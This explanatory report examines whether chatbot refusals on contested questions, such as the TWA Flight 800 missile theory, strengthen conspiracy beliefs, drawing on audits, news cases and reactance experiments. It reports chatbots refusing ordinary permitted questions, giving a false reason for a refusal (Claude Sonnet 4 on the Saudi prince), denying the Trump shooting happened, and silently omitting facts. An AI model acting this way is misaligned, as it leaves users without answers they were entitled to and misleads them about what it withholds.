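# How AI refusals may strengthen the beliefs they decline to discuss

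## What counts as a refusal and what it could do to a belief

A refusal is any reply in which an AI system withholds all or part of what a user asked for, whatever the wording. For example, a chatbot refuses when it responds to "Was TWA Flight 800 shot down by a Navy missile?" with "I can't answer that". Developers train chatbots to refuse mainly to keep them from helping people cause harm. But chatbots also refuse some questions about disputed events, and the user may then be more inclined to believe the disputed claim than if the chatbot had given a proper answer.

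TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound from New York for Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The official report, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean Trans World Airlines Flight 800*, gives the probable cause as an explosion of the center wing fuel tank, most likely after a short circuit. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) used as their test case the rival theory that the Navy hit the plane by accident and the government has hidden it ever since. That theory grew out of reports from witnesses who saw streaks of light in the sky. Investigators concluded that most of these witnesses had seen burning fuel from the crippled aircraft.

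The account of an accidental missile strike is a conspiracy theory because it alleges a cover-up. A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret work of powerful people with harmful aims, which an accident alone would not be. Calling the account a conspiracy theory does not settle whether it is true, and a person who asks a chatbot about the missile may not have a view yet.

### Five kinds of reply

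*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts chatbot replies into five strategies, from flat refusal to full compliance. Its four kinds of refusal apply well to contested claims, but "full compliance" does not, because it could mean a careful account of the evidence or, if the user asked for one, an essay arguing that the Navy did it. Engagement is a more useful category here. In an engaged reply, the chatbot discusses the claim and the evidence for and against it, whether or not it agrees.

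| Kind of reply | What the chatbot does | A possible reply about Flight 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines, with no reason and no alternative | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and states why | "I can't discuss that, because speculation about the crash could hurt the victims' families." |
| Redirection | Declines and points to another topic or source | "I can't go into that, but the National Transportation Safety Board has published its findings." |
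| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out the rest without saying so | "TWA Flight 800 was a Boeing 747 that crashed off Long Island in 1996. Air accidents often have complicated causes." |
| Engagement | Discusses the claim and the evidence | "The evidence points to a fuel-tank explosion. Many witnesses did report a streak of light, which investigators put down to burning fuel, and what ignited the tank is not certain." |

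A bare "No" fits none of these rows. It answers the question, but it gives the user nothing to weigh.

Real replies often mix the kinds. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and coded how the models declined. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals and no reason in 23%. More than half of the refusals offered a different topic or some other help, and 39% went on to supply substitute content, so a reply that starts with a reason may well end as a redirection. Only three models, all older, usually gave no reason; one of them, GPT-4o, gave none in 92% of its refusals. The prompts concerned topics such as violent crime and self-harm, so the proportions could be quite different for a question about a plane crash.

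Partial compliance is the awkward case because nothing in the reply marks it as a refusal. A user who knows little about Flight 800 might mistake the vague answer for a complete one. Developers' own guidelines discourage this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows the model to withhold its reasons but calls for it to be open about not helping. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, ranks an open refusal above a lie of omission in the rare cases where a straight answer would expose protected information. Users may see it differently, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated partial compliance the most favorably of the four kinds of refusal.

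### How refusals arise

The one-line reply about Flight 800 would fall short of OpenAI's own standard. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, since revised, states that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square, and it rejects both a reply that changes the subject and a pleasant history of the square that omits the 1989 massacre. But in a March 2026 post, OpenAI described the document as a target and did not claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

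Training is the most obvious source of unwanted refusals. A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests can also decline harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question containing the words "missile" and "shot down". Askell and Carlsmith include judging a request harmful by its superficial features among the errors they want Claude to avoid.

A refusal can also come from the operator, the business that builds a product on the model and writes instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss current weather conditions. The instruction looks odd out of context, but a new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give operators the same benefit of the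 doubt. An airline would have at least as good a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from discussing crashes.

Filters, which are separate programs, can also block a request so that the model never replies to it. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a filter blocked the request and the researchers received an error instead of a reply. Users also may not know which model is replying. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 ChatGPT was routing sensitive parts of some conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected, although it would name the active model if asked.

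These refusals can look the same to a user. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, operators' instructions are private by default, and the model should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The document's sample replies use "Sorry, I can't help with that" both to guard against a catastrophe, when a user asks about multiplying a biological agent, and to protect a style rule, when a user asks whether the model's instructions mention the word "delve". However, if hidden instructions materially change an answer, the model should acknowledge the conflict in broad terms, unless the instructions are explicitly marked confidential.

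The reasons that models give don't help much either. Only 6% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' sample cited a policy or rule, and a model can give an ethical reason for a limit that its developer imposed for legal or commercial reasons. So the person who asked about Flight 800 usually cannot tell whether the model was overcautious or the airline was nervous about the topic, and has to come up with their own explanation for the refusal.

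### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A user who reads "I can't answer that" may think it more likely that a missile hit the plane (belief in the claim), or may come to think that someone is keeping the truth about the crash from the public (belief in suppression). Or the user may think less of the chatbot.

Believing a claim is different from believing that information about it is being suppressed. Someone might suspect the government of hiding an embarrassing failure of airline regulation and still find the missile story absurd. Nyhan and colleagues asked participants to rate the two beliefs as separate statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Among people who had read only a short, balanced introduction to the dispute, the average rating was 2.79 for a government cover-up and 2.50 for a missile fired by the US military. The gap is small, but it means that we cannot treat a study that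 measures only suspicion of a cover-up as a study of belief in the missile.

A user who sees a refusal as suppression must also decide who is responsible. They could conclude that the government is hiding the cause of the crash, or only that an AI company has told its chatbot to avoid the topic. The second conclusion may be correct, since the chatbot did withhold an answer and operators do give such instructions. It is more doubtful to infer that the chatbot isn't allowed to discuss a claim because the claim is true.

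Chatbot researchers have found dislike of the AI system the easiest outcome to measure. Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants rate replies on measures including helpfulness, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the system again. They did not measure whether participants came to believe a claim more strongly or thought that anyone was hiding something. A frustrating refusal may leave a person's opinion of Flight 800 unchanged. It could still matter later if the person stops consulting the chatbot or discounts its next answer, but that further effect needs its own evidence.

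### Four routes from a refusal to a stronger belief

There are at least four ways in which a refusal could leave someone believing in the missile more than an answer would have.

Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or lost. The user assumed they were free to ask about a plane crash until the chatbot refused. They may now want the answer more, and may find the claim they feel barred from considering more appealing. This can happen even if the user has no theory about why the chatbot refused.

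In an inference of suppression, the user reasons that the chatbot would say so if the missile story were false, so it must be withholding something true or damaging to someone powerful. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often chatbots also refuse to discuss false claims. If they often do, the refusal is weak evidence about the Navy.

Loss of a correction does not depend on how the user reacts to the refusal. A user who asks about a mistaken belief or a half-formed suspicion and is refused does not hear about the fuel tank or the burning fuel that witnesses took for a missile.

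The last way a refusal could strengthen a belief is by leading the user to worse sources. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, which is plainly considerate for most requests. But a user whose question about Flight 800 is refused might turn either to the accident investigators' findings or to the 2013 documentary alleging that the investigation was a cover-up.

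How a refusal could strengthen a belief depends on the kind of refusal. Partial compliance is unlikely to cause reactance or an inference of suppression if the user doesn't notice the omission, but the user still misses the correction. Redirecting the user to a good source might provide the correction, if the user consults it. A direct refusal could strengthen the belief in all four ways.

### Stronger than before, or stronger than after a good answer

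Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a missile hit the plane. A good answer would lower this to 25%, but after a refusal it stays at 40%. The belief is then stronger than it would have been after the answer, but no stronger than it was before the question. Only a rise above 40% after the refusal, say to 50%, would be a boomerang effect, which is a change of attitude in the opposite direction to the one a message or restriction was meant to produce.

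Much of the evidence supports only the claim that a refusal leaves a belief stronger than a good answer would, and most of it does not come from chatbots. In Nyhan and colleagues' first experiment, on government documents about Flight 800, average conspiracy belief was 2.32 among people who read the documents in full, 2.52 among those who read the same text with black boxes that made it look censored, and 2.60 in a control group that read no such documents. The apparent censorship undid most of the documents' effect but did not push belief above the control group's level. However, those readers could still see the correcting text, and a user who gets a direct refusal cannot, so the result does not show what withholding would do on its own.

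Only some of these routes could raise a belief above where it started. Losing a correction cannot, because it leaves the belief unchanged. Reactance and the inference of suppression could, if they are strong enough. A bad source could raise the belief a great deal, but then the source has persuaded the user and the refusal only sent them there.

To show that refusals turn people into believers, a study has to find that belief rises from its starting point. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should refuse or answer needs to compare the effects of those two options instead. For that decision, a lost correction matters even if no user ever reacts against the refusal. But the developer also has to consider how good the answer would be. A chatbot that garbled the facts of the investigation, or went along with the missile story to please the user, could easily do worse than one that said "I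 can't answer that".

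## When chatbots decline contested questions and how the public has read it

Chatbots answer most questions about well-known conspiracy theories. The questions they refuse tend to be about elections, living political leaders and conflicts such as the war in Gaza. Refusals can also be inconsistent, with one person getting an answer and another being refused when they ask the same question on the same morning.

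### Questions about conspiracy theories

In November 2024, researchers at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia audited how chatbots handle contested questions. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) reports their tests of ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Elon Musk's Grok-2 Mini. They also tested Grok's joking "Fun Mode", which they counted as a seventh chatbot.

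They asked about five long-debunked theories: that secret government actors spread harmful substances from aircraft (chemtrails), that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind John F. Kennedy's assassination, that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and that a global plot is replacing white populations. They also asked about four theories that were in the news at the time: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets, that Donald Trump had staged the July 2024 attempt on his own life, and that he or his advisers had rigged the 2024 election.

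The researchers wrote the questions for a "casually curious" user, someone who has seen a meme or heard a politician's claim and wants to know more. Some questions were neutral, such as why people think the attempt on Trump's life was staged. Others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The researchers asked each question on its own, with no follow-up. They coded every reply for ten features, including whether the chatbot avoided responding, countered the theory with facts, pointed to reliable sources or treated both sides as equally credible. A reply could have more than one feature.

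Only Gemini often avoided responding. It answered 36 of the questions, mostly political ones, with a stock reply that began "I can't help with that right now" and suggested trying Google Search. FitzGerald and colleagues do not give the total number of questions, but they describe a sample of 63 replies as about a tenth of their data. That implies around 90 questions per chatbot, so Gemini may have refused about 40% of them. The other six chatbots usually described the theory they were asked about, and most of them then countered it with facts.

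How firmly the chatbots countered conspiracy theories depended on the subject. They were most consistent in countering theories about September 11, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails and Hurricane Milton, and weaker on the claims that Trump had staged the shooting or rigged the election. They were largely noncommittal on the Kennedy assassination, and some recommended books and documentaries that promote the theories about it. They showed disapproval most openly when a question had a racist premise. Even Grok's Fun Mode did not present two sides when a question about September 11 alleged Israeli involvement.

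FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies design their guardrails selectively and take particular care not to look racist. This is plausible, but the researchers could see only the replies, not the instructions or training behind them. They note that the Kennedy assassination still has open questions. A chatbot that followed the evidence with equal care on every subject would sound less certain about Kennedy than about Obama's birth certificate.

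The chatbots countered the theory at least as often when the user seemed to believe it already, in 78% of replies to leading questions compared with 73% of replies to neutral ones.

The audit did not include users. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that bluntly shutting down a question may do nearly as much damage as endorsing the theory. They base this on the "backfire effect", the idea that corrections can entrench a mistaken belief, but they elsewhere call that effect disputed, and a refusal is not a correction. Their more concrete worry is that if Gemini refuses to answer, the user will ask Grok instead. In Fun Mode, Grok answered a question about September 11 by listing websites that promote the inside-job theory, though it added that experts contest them.

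### Fewer refusals since 2024

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and later tests point to fewer refusals. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly prompts the leading chatbots with false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots did not answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 but answered all of them in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to cite their knowledge cutoff or decline to weigh in now answer from whatever they find online.

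NewsGuard classifies every reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, so the share of debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. On net, corrections and falsehoods replaced the missing refusals in roughly equal measure.

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains that a non-response can be a statement that the chatbot lacks the context to judge, so these figures don't only count refusals to discuss sensitive topics. The results also fluctuate from month to month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), a month before the figure of zero, 11 chatbots gave no answer 5% of the time and repeated the false claim 20% of the time. By January 2026 the share of false answers was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

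Gemini used to send people to Google Search, which may not have been safer than answering them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots with search engines on false narratives from foreign propaganda. The search engines failed more often than the chatbots, even though reporters counted a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page of results gave false information.

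### Politics, war and named leaders

Gemini had been the most cautious chatbot for some time. In spring 2024, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots for *We Tested AI Censorship*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo. Gemini refused half of them, including "Where is Gaza". ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the same three, about pornographic websites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok refused none. All five discussed whether the US government told the truth about COVID-19.

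Two years later the ranking was quite different. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates of 10% or less on a set of political requests: 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. The prompts were not the same as Gizmodo's, so the difference is not a measured trend.

Refusal rates differ widely between subjects, and sometimes between users. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers gave models prompts on political topics along with a biography of an imaginary user. Meta's Llama models refused most often on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the imaginary user's race and by 13 points with their ideology. Two real users who found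 that a model had answered one of them and refused the other would have good reason to wonder why.

Chatbots refuse requests to criticize a government more often than they refuse questions of fact. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about the leaders and institutions of ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticize the authorities, such as Chile and the United Kingdom, and 34% of those about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of those restrictions apply.

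The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders, and they refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. But the Board counted a reply as a refusal if it discussed both sides without choosing yes or no, and many such replies would be engagement as this report uses the term. None of the Board's prompts asked whether a disputed claim was true.

The reasons the models gave are more relevant to suspicion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote all five flyers against Trump. In one refusal, it ruled out criticizing the prince "or any other specific political leader". As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such general rule existed. A user who tried both names would see that this reason was false, and could easily conclude that someone was protecting the prince.

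The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way, and it warns that users may suspect government influence with no way to confirm or disprove it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, also covers a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots. They attributed the difference to governments shaping much of the non-English text on which the models train.

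### Chinese models and well-founded suspicion

A user who suspects censorship is probably right about some models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that it had censored on social media. They usually asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

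| Model | Country | Year tested | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

Chinese rules give companies a strong reason to build models that decline contested questions. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit, among other things, content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and the regulator can fine them or shut them down.

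Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese models refuse more because their training text is already censored. If so, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's country. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that it does not just reflect Chinese models being less capable or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate among them, though its academic origins could also explain that.

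Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. It found that three models refused about a fifth of the political items that they had themselves classified as not mobilizing people for collective action, and DeepSeek had the highest rate. If a model classifies a request as harmless in this respect and still refuses it, it is unlikely to have refused because it misunderstood the request.

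The Chinese models' refusals were the most visible part of the problem, because a user who gets "I can't answer that" at least knows that something is missing. Between 8% and 22% of these models' replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the analysis. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Another reply, on internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet lawfully. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know the history may ask such questions just to test the model, whereas those who know little are more likely to want the facts, and so lose more.

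DeepSeek's refusals are fairly good evidence that someone does not want the subject discussed, though not that any particular claim about it is true.

### What the developers' rules ask for

American developers' published rules mostly favor answering. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about the February 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI asks its models to be willing to explore "any topic from any perspective" while avoiding an agenda of their own, and adds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. OpenAI still rules out help with causing harm, such as detailed instructions for building a bomb, but that limit has little bearing on contested questions such as who shot Kennedy.

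A model can discuss a conspiracy theory without treating it as credible. The German technology site heise tested this when it covered the new rules. In heise's *Model Specs*, ChatGPT answers questions about lizard people and a flat earth by calling both conspiracy narratives.

Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude separates questions on which informed people disagree from those on which the evidence is clear. On contested questions, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. If a user asks for its opinion, it may decline while acknowledging that it has one, so the user can see that it is withholding it. Where the evidence is clear, such as on whether the earth is round, Claude should say so plainly even if some people won't like it. Most of the nine theories in the Queensland audit belong in this second group.

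The Oversight Board noted that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed" and that Google had announced no comparable effort for Gemini. Yet Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two models most reluctant to give a political opinion. Google did announce in December 2023 that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot would answer. That policy probably explains many of the stock replies that FitzGerald and colleagues collected just after the 2024 election.

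### Three refusals that made the news

On July 13, 2024, a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. When people asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook and WhatsApp, about the shooting, it gave a generic reply that it could not provide information. In some cases it said the shooting had not happened. Screenshots spread, and critics accused Meta of hiding the event to hurt Trump's campaign. Trump accused Meta and Google of trying to rig the election, though he was mainly complaining about Google's search results and a photograph of the shooting that Facebook had wrongly labeled as altered.

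Meta said it had programmed Meta AI not to answer questions about the attempt because chatbots are unreliable on breaking news. It admitted that it should have updated the replies sooner, and attributed the chatbot's denials to hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. The critics were right that Meta had told its chatbot to avoid the subject, but Meta's account contradicts the motive they attributed to it.

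In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its replies would break off with an error message. Many people guessed that the name belonged to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family that has featured in antisemitic conspiracy theories for two centuries, and that he had arranged to have it removed. He denied making any such request. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again.

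The company did not explain why the tool had flagged that name. Several other names also stopped ChatGPT, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty of bribery, so it was reasonable to suspect that OpenAI blocked some names for a reason. But nobody had asked ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory. The error itself led people to look for an explanation, and some turned to a theory they already knew.

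In the third case, a government chatbot was asked about real conspiracy theories. The Trump administration launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, to help people find federal information and services. On its first day, the site's chatbot, which runs on Gemini and Grok, contradicted the president on several points. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Democrats were delighted, and Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of it saying that Joe Biden had won.

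The next morning the reporter Avery Lotz asked the chatbot who won in 2020, and it refused to answer. According to Lotz (2026), *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, in the news site Axios, it replied that it does not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave similar replies to questions about the attack on the Capitol and Obama's birthplace. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that day. On the day of the refusals, the chatbot continued to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times.

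The obvious inference was that the administration had blocked its own chatbot from answering. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the guardrails could be shaping answers to suit the president or his party, but that chance could also be the cause. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered more ordinary explanations. The questions might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it randomly refuses some of the time. Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or the site might be repeating stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate information. The agency responsible did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot declined to reveal its instructions.

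Whatever their cause, these refusals withheld corrections. Someone who suspected that Obama was born in Kenya, and asked when the chatbot was refusing, did not learn from the government's website that he was born in Hawaii. No reporter found out whether anyone took a refusal as confirmation, though it is easy to imagine, particularly if the person had heard that the chatbot had answered the question the day before.

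None of the three cases shows whether a refusal changed what users believed, because nobody asked them before and after. We know about these cases because some people found a refusal strange enough to post a screenshot or write an article, while those who shrugged it off left no record. The people who complained mostly accused a company or a government of hiding something, which is a belief about suppression rather than about the disputed claim, and many of them probably distrusted it already. Officials can share that distrust. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy against AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons, a concern Calvert considers speculative. Suspicion of chatbots is easy to document, but it would take experiments to find out whether a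 refusal makes anyone more confident that Obama was born in Kenya.

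## Reactance: why a blocked answer can become more attractive

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm published a theory of how people respond when someone restricts what they can do or think. He called this response psychological reactance, and it is still a standard explanation for the appeal of forbidden things. When a chatbot won't discuss the crash of TWA Flight 800, the user will probably want the answer more. It is a much stronger claim that the user will also find the theory that a missile hit the plane more convincing. The most direct evidence for that claim comes from three experiments in the 1970s in which researchers told students that someone had censored a speech.

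### From a freedom to its restoration

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on reactance, divides Brehm's theory into four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, arousal and restoration.

People feel reactance only if they first believe that they are free to do something, which means knowing that they could do it and feeling able to. Without that belief, there is no freedom to threaten, as Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. Someone who has always assumed that chatbots avoid the subject of plane crashes should therefore feel no reactance when told "I can't answer that". People who had seen America.gov's chatbot say who won the 2020 election, and got a refusal the next day, had more reason to feel that they had lost something.

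Next, something must threaten the freedom or eliminate it. Pressure to follow advice threatens it, because the person can still ignore the advice, while an outright ban eliminates it. A direct refusal does a bit of both, because the user can't get the answer in that reply but can still reword the question or search the web.

Reactance should be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when nothing else would meet the same need. Worchel's encyclopedia entry, *Reactance Theory*, describes an experiment in which Brehm and Marcia Weinraub gave two-year-olds a choice between a toy behind a barrier and one that was freely available. The children were more likely to go for the blocked toy when the barrier was high and the other toy was of a different type. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's refusal to discuss Flight 800 should provoke less reactance in a user who thinks another website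 would do just as well. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have not studied this part of the theory much.

The third step, arousal, is the reactance itself, and for decades nobody measured it. Brehm thought it could only be inferred from its effects. According to Reynolds-Tylus, researchers then began citing reactance whenever a persuasive message failed. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a direct measure. Participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders then count the negative thoughts. A model that treated the anger and the negative thoughts as parts of a single state fitted their data best, and later studies have mostly found the same.

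People can get angry at a message for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar, so researchers also ask whether they felt their freedom was threatened, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) found that a sequence of perceived threat followed by reactance fitted the results better than the alternatives. However, *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), a study of humor in persuasive messages, found that a humorous appeal could affect anger and negative thoughts without changing how threatened people felt. Refusals would raise the same problem, because an unhelpful reply is annoying whether or not it restricts anyone. The frustration ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected from chatbot users are therefore not enough to show reactance.

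Finally, people try to restore the freedom. They may do so directly, by doing what someone has told them not to do. In one study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They may also do so indirectly, by watching other people do the forbidden thing, doing something similar, criticizing whoever imposed the restriction, or liking the forbidden option more. A user who cannot get an answer about Flight 800 could ask another chatbot, decide that this one is useless, or become more sympathetic to the missile theory. Only the last is a change of belief, and Brehm's theory doesn't predict which a given person will choose.

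The theory also doesn't clearly predict what happens after a second refusal. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes people more sensitive to the next, but also a "decoy" effect, in which people vent their reactance on the first message and have less left for the second. People who repeatedly fail to restore the freedom may give up. The theory is therefore consistent with a user becoming either furious or resigned after having to reword a question four times.

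### To know, to ask or to believe

A refusal such as "I can't answer that" could threaten the user's freedom to know what happened to the plane, to ask about it, or to believe that the Navy shot it down.

These possibilities lead to different predictions. A user who feels barred from knowing should look for the information, and finding it would restore the freedom. One who feels barred from asking might ask again, perhaps more provocatively. Neither needs to change their mind about the crash. Reactance gives a person a motive to believe in the missile only if they feel someone is trying to stop them from believing in it. A direct refusal contains no instruction about what to believe. An explained refusal might come close to giving one, for example if the chatbot said it wouldn't discuss a harmful conspiracy theory.

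People seem to value the freedom to choose their own opinions. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedoms to hold an attitude, to change it and to avoid committing to any position among those a persuader can threaten. Pressure can even put people off an opinion they already hold, as Sensenig and Brehm (1968) showed in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*. They told female students at Duke University that they would write essays on issues such as federal aid to church-run schools, and that another student would decide which side both of them took. Each student then received a note, supposedly from the other student, choosing the side she herself had favored at the start.

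Some of the notes were polite: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." Students who received one became slightly more committed to their opinion, by 1.37 points on a 31-point scale. Other notes were blunt: "I've decided we will both agree with this." On average, a blunt note moved students only 0.27 points away from their original opinion if they expected to be free to choose for the remaining four essays, but 4.17 points away if they expected the other student to decide all five.

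This was a true boomerang effect, since Sensenig and Brehm measured opinions before and after the note. Producing it took a direct order on what to argue and the prospect of four more such orders, which is much more pressure than a chatbot applies when it declines a question. Sensenig and Brehm thought reactance would usually weaken a message's influence rather than reverse it, because messages often contain good arguments or come from experts, and because people don't care much about many issues.

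### The censorship experiments

The censorship experiments resemble a refusal more closely because the researchers withheld a message instead of delivering a forceful one. In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) describe two earlier studies as well as their own.

Richard Ashmore and two colleagues presented the first of these at a conference in 1971. They told students that the dean had censored a speech the students were due to hear in favor of a certain position. These students agreed with the position more than a control group who had only been asked their opinion. The effect appeared whether or not students had agreed with the position beforehand. Ashmore's team concluded that the dean had threatened the students' freedom to hold the position, and that the students had adopted it to reassert that freedom.

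Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold saw another possible explanation in the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds that people like their opinions to fit with their feelings about others. If students dislike the dean and learn that the dean objects to a speech, they can make the two fit by siding with the speech. On this account, the students were reacting to the censor rather than to the loss of the speech.

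To separate the two explanations, Worchel and Arnold (1973) varied the censor. They chose an issue on which students were neutral and told them that a group they either liked or disliked had blocked the speech. Balance theory alone would predict that students would move toward the speech's position only when they disliked the censor. Students moved toward it in both cases and also wanted to hear the speech more, as reactance theory predicted.

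In some sessions, though, the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the speech anyway. This restored the students' freedom to hear it, but they still knew what the censor thought. Their feelings about the censor now mattered. Compared with students who had heard nothing about censorship, those who disliked the censor agreed with the speech more, and those who liked the censor agreed with it less.

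Someone who finds an answer a minute after a chatbot refuses to give it is in much the same position as the students in those sessions. The person has lost nothing, but now believes that the company behind the chatbot disapproves of the subject. Their reaction may depend on how they feel about the company.

### The 1975 experiment

For the third experiment, Worchel and colleagues recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. An experimenter told small groups that they would hear a tape arguing either that "police should never be allowed on university campuses", which students generally opposed, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which they generally supported. He then said he couldn't play it because a campus group had objected.

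The group was either the YM-YWCA, a Christian association that students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right organization that they didn't. Half of the students also heard that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject and wanted the speech held back until it had analyzed the results. This was meant to make the censor seem expert. The two speeches, two censors and two levels of expertise made eight censorship conditions. In two control conditions, students expected to hear one of the speeches and learned nothing about censorship.

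The students rated how much they wanted to hear the tape. A second experimenter, who didn't know which condition they were in, then asked for their opinions in a seemingly unrelated survey. Both scales ran from 1 to 21, with lower numbers meaning more desire to hear the speech and more agreement with it.

| Who censored the police speech | Agreement with its position (1 = agree, 21 = disagree) | Desire to hear it (1 = very much, 21 = very little) |
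|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 16.44 | about 10.6 |
| Liked, expert | 17.52 | 13.86 |
| Liked, not expert | 12.42 | 4.82 |
| Disliked, expert | 10.95 | 4.81 |
| Disliked, not expert | 11.50 | 5.43 |

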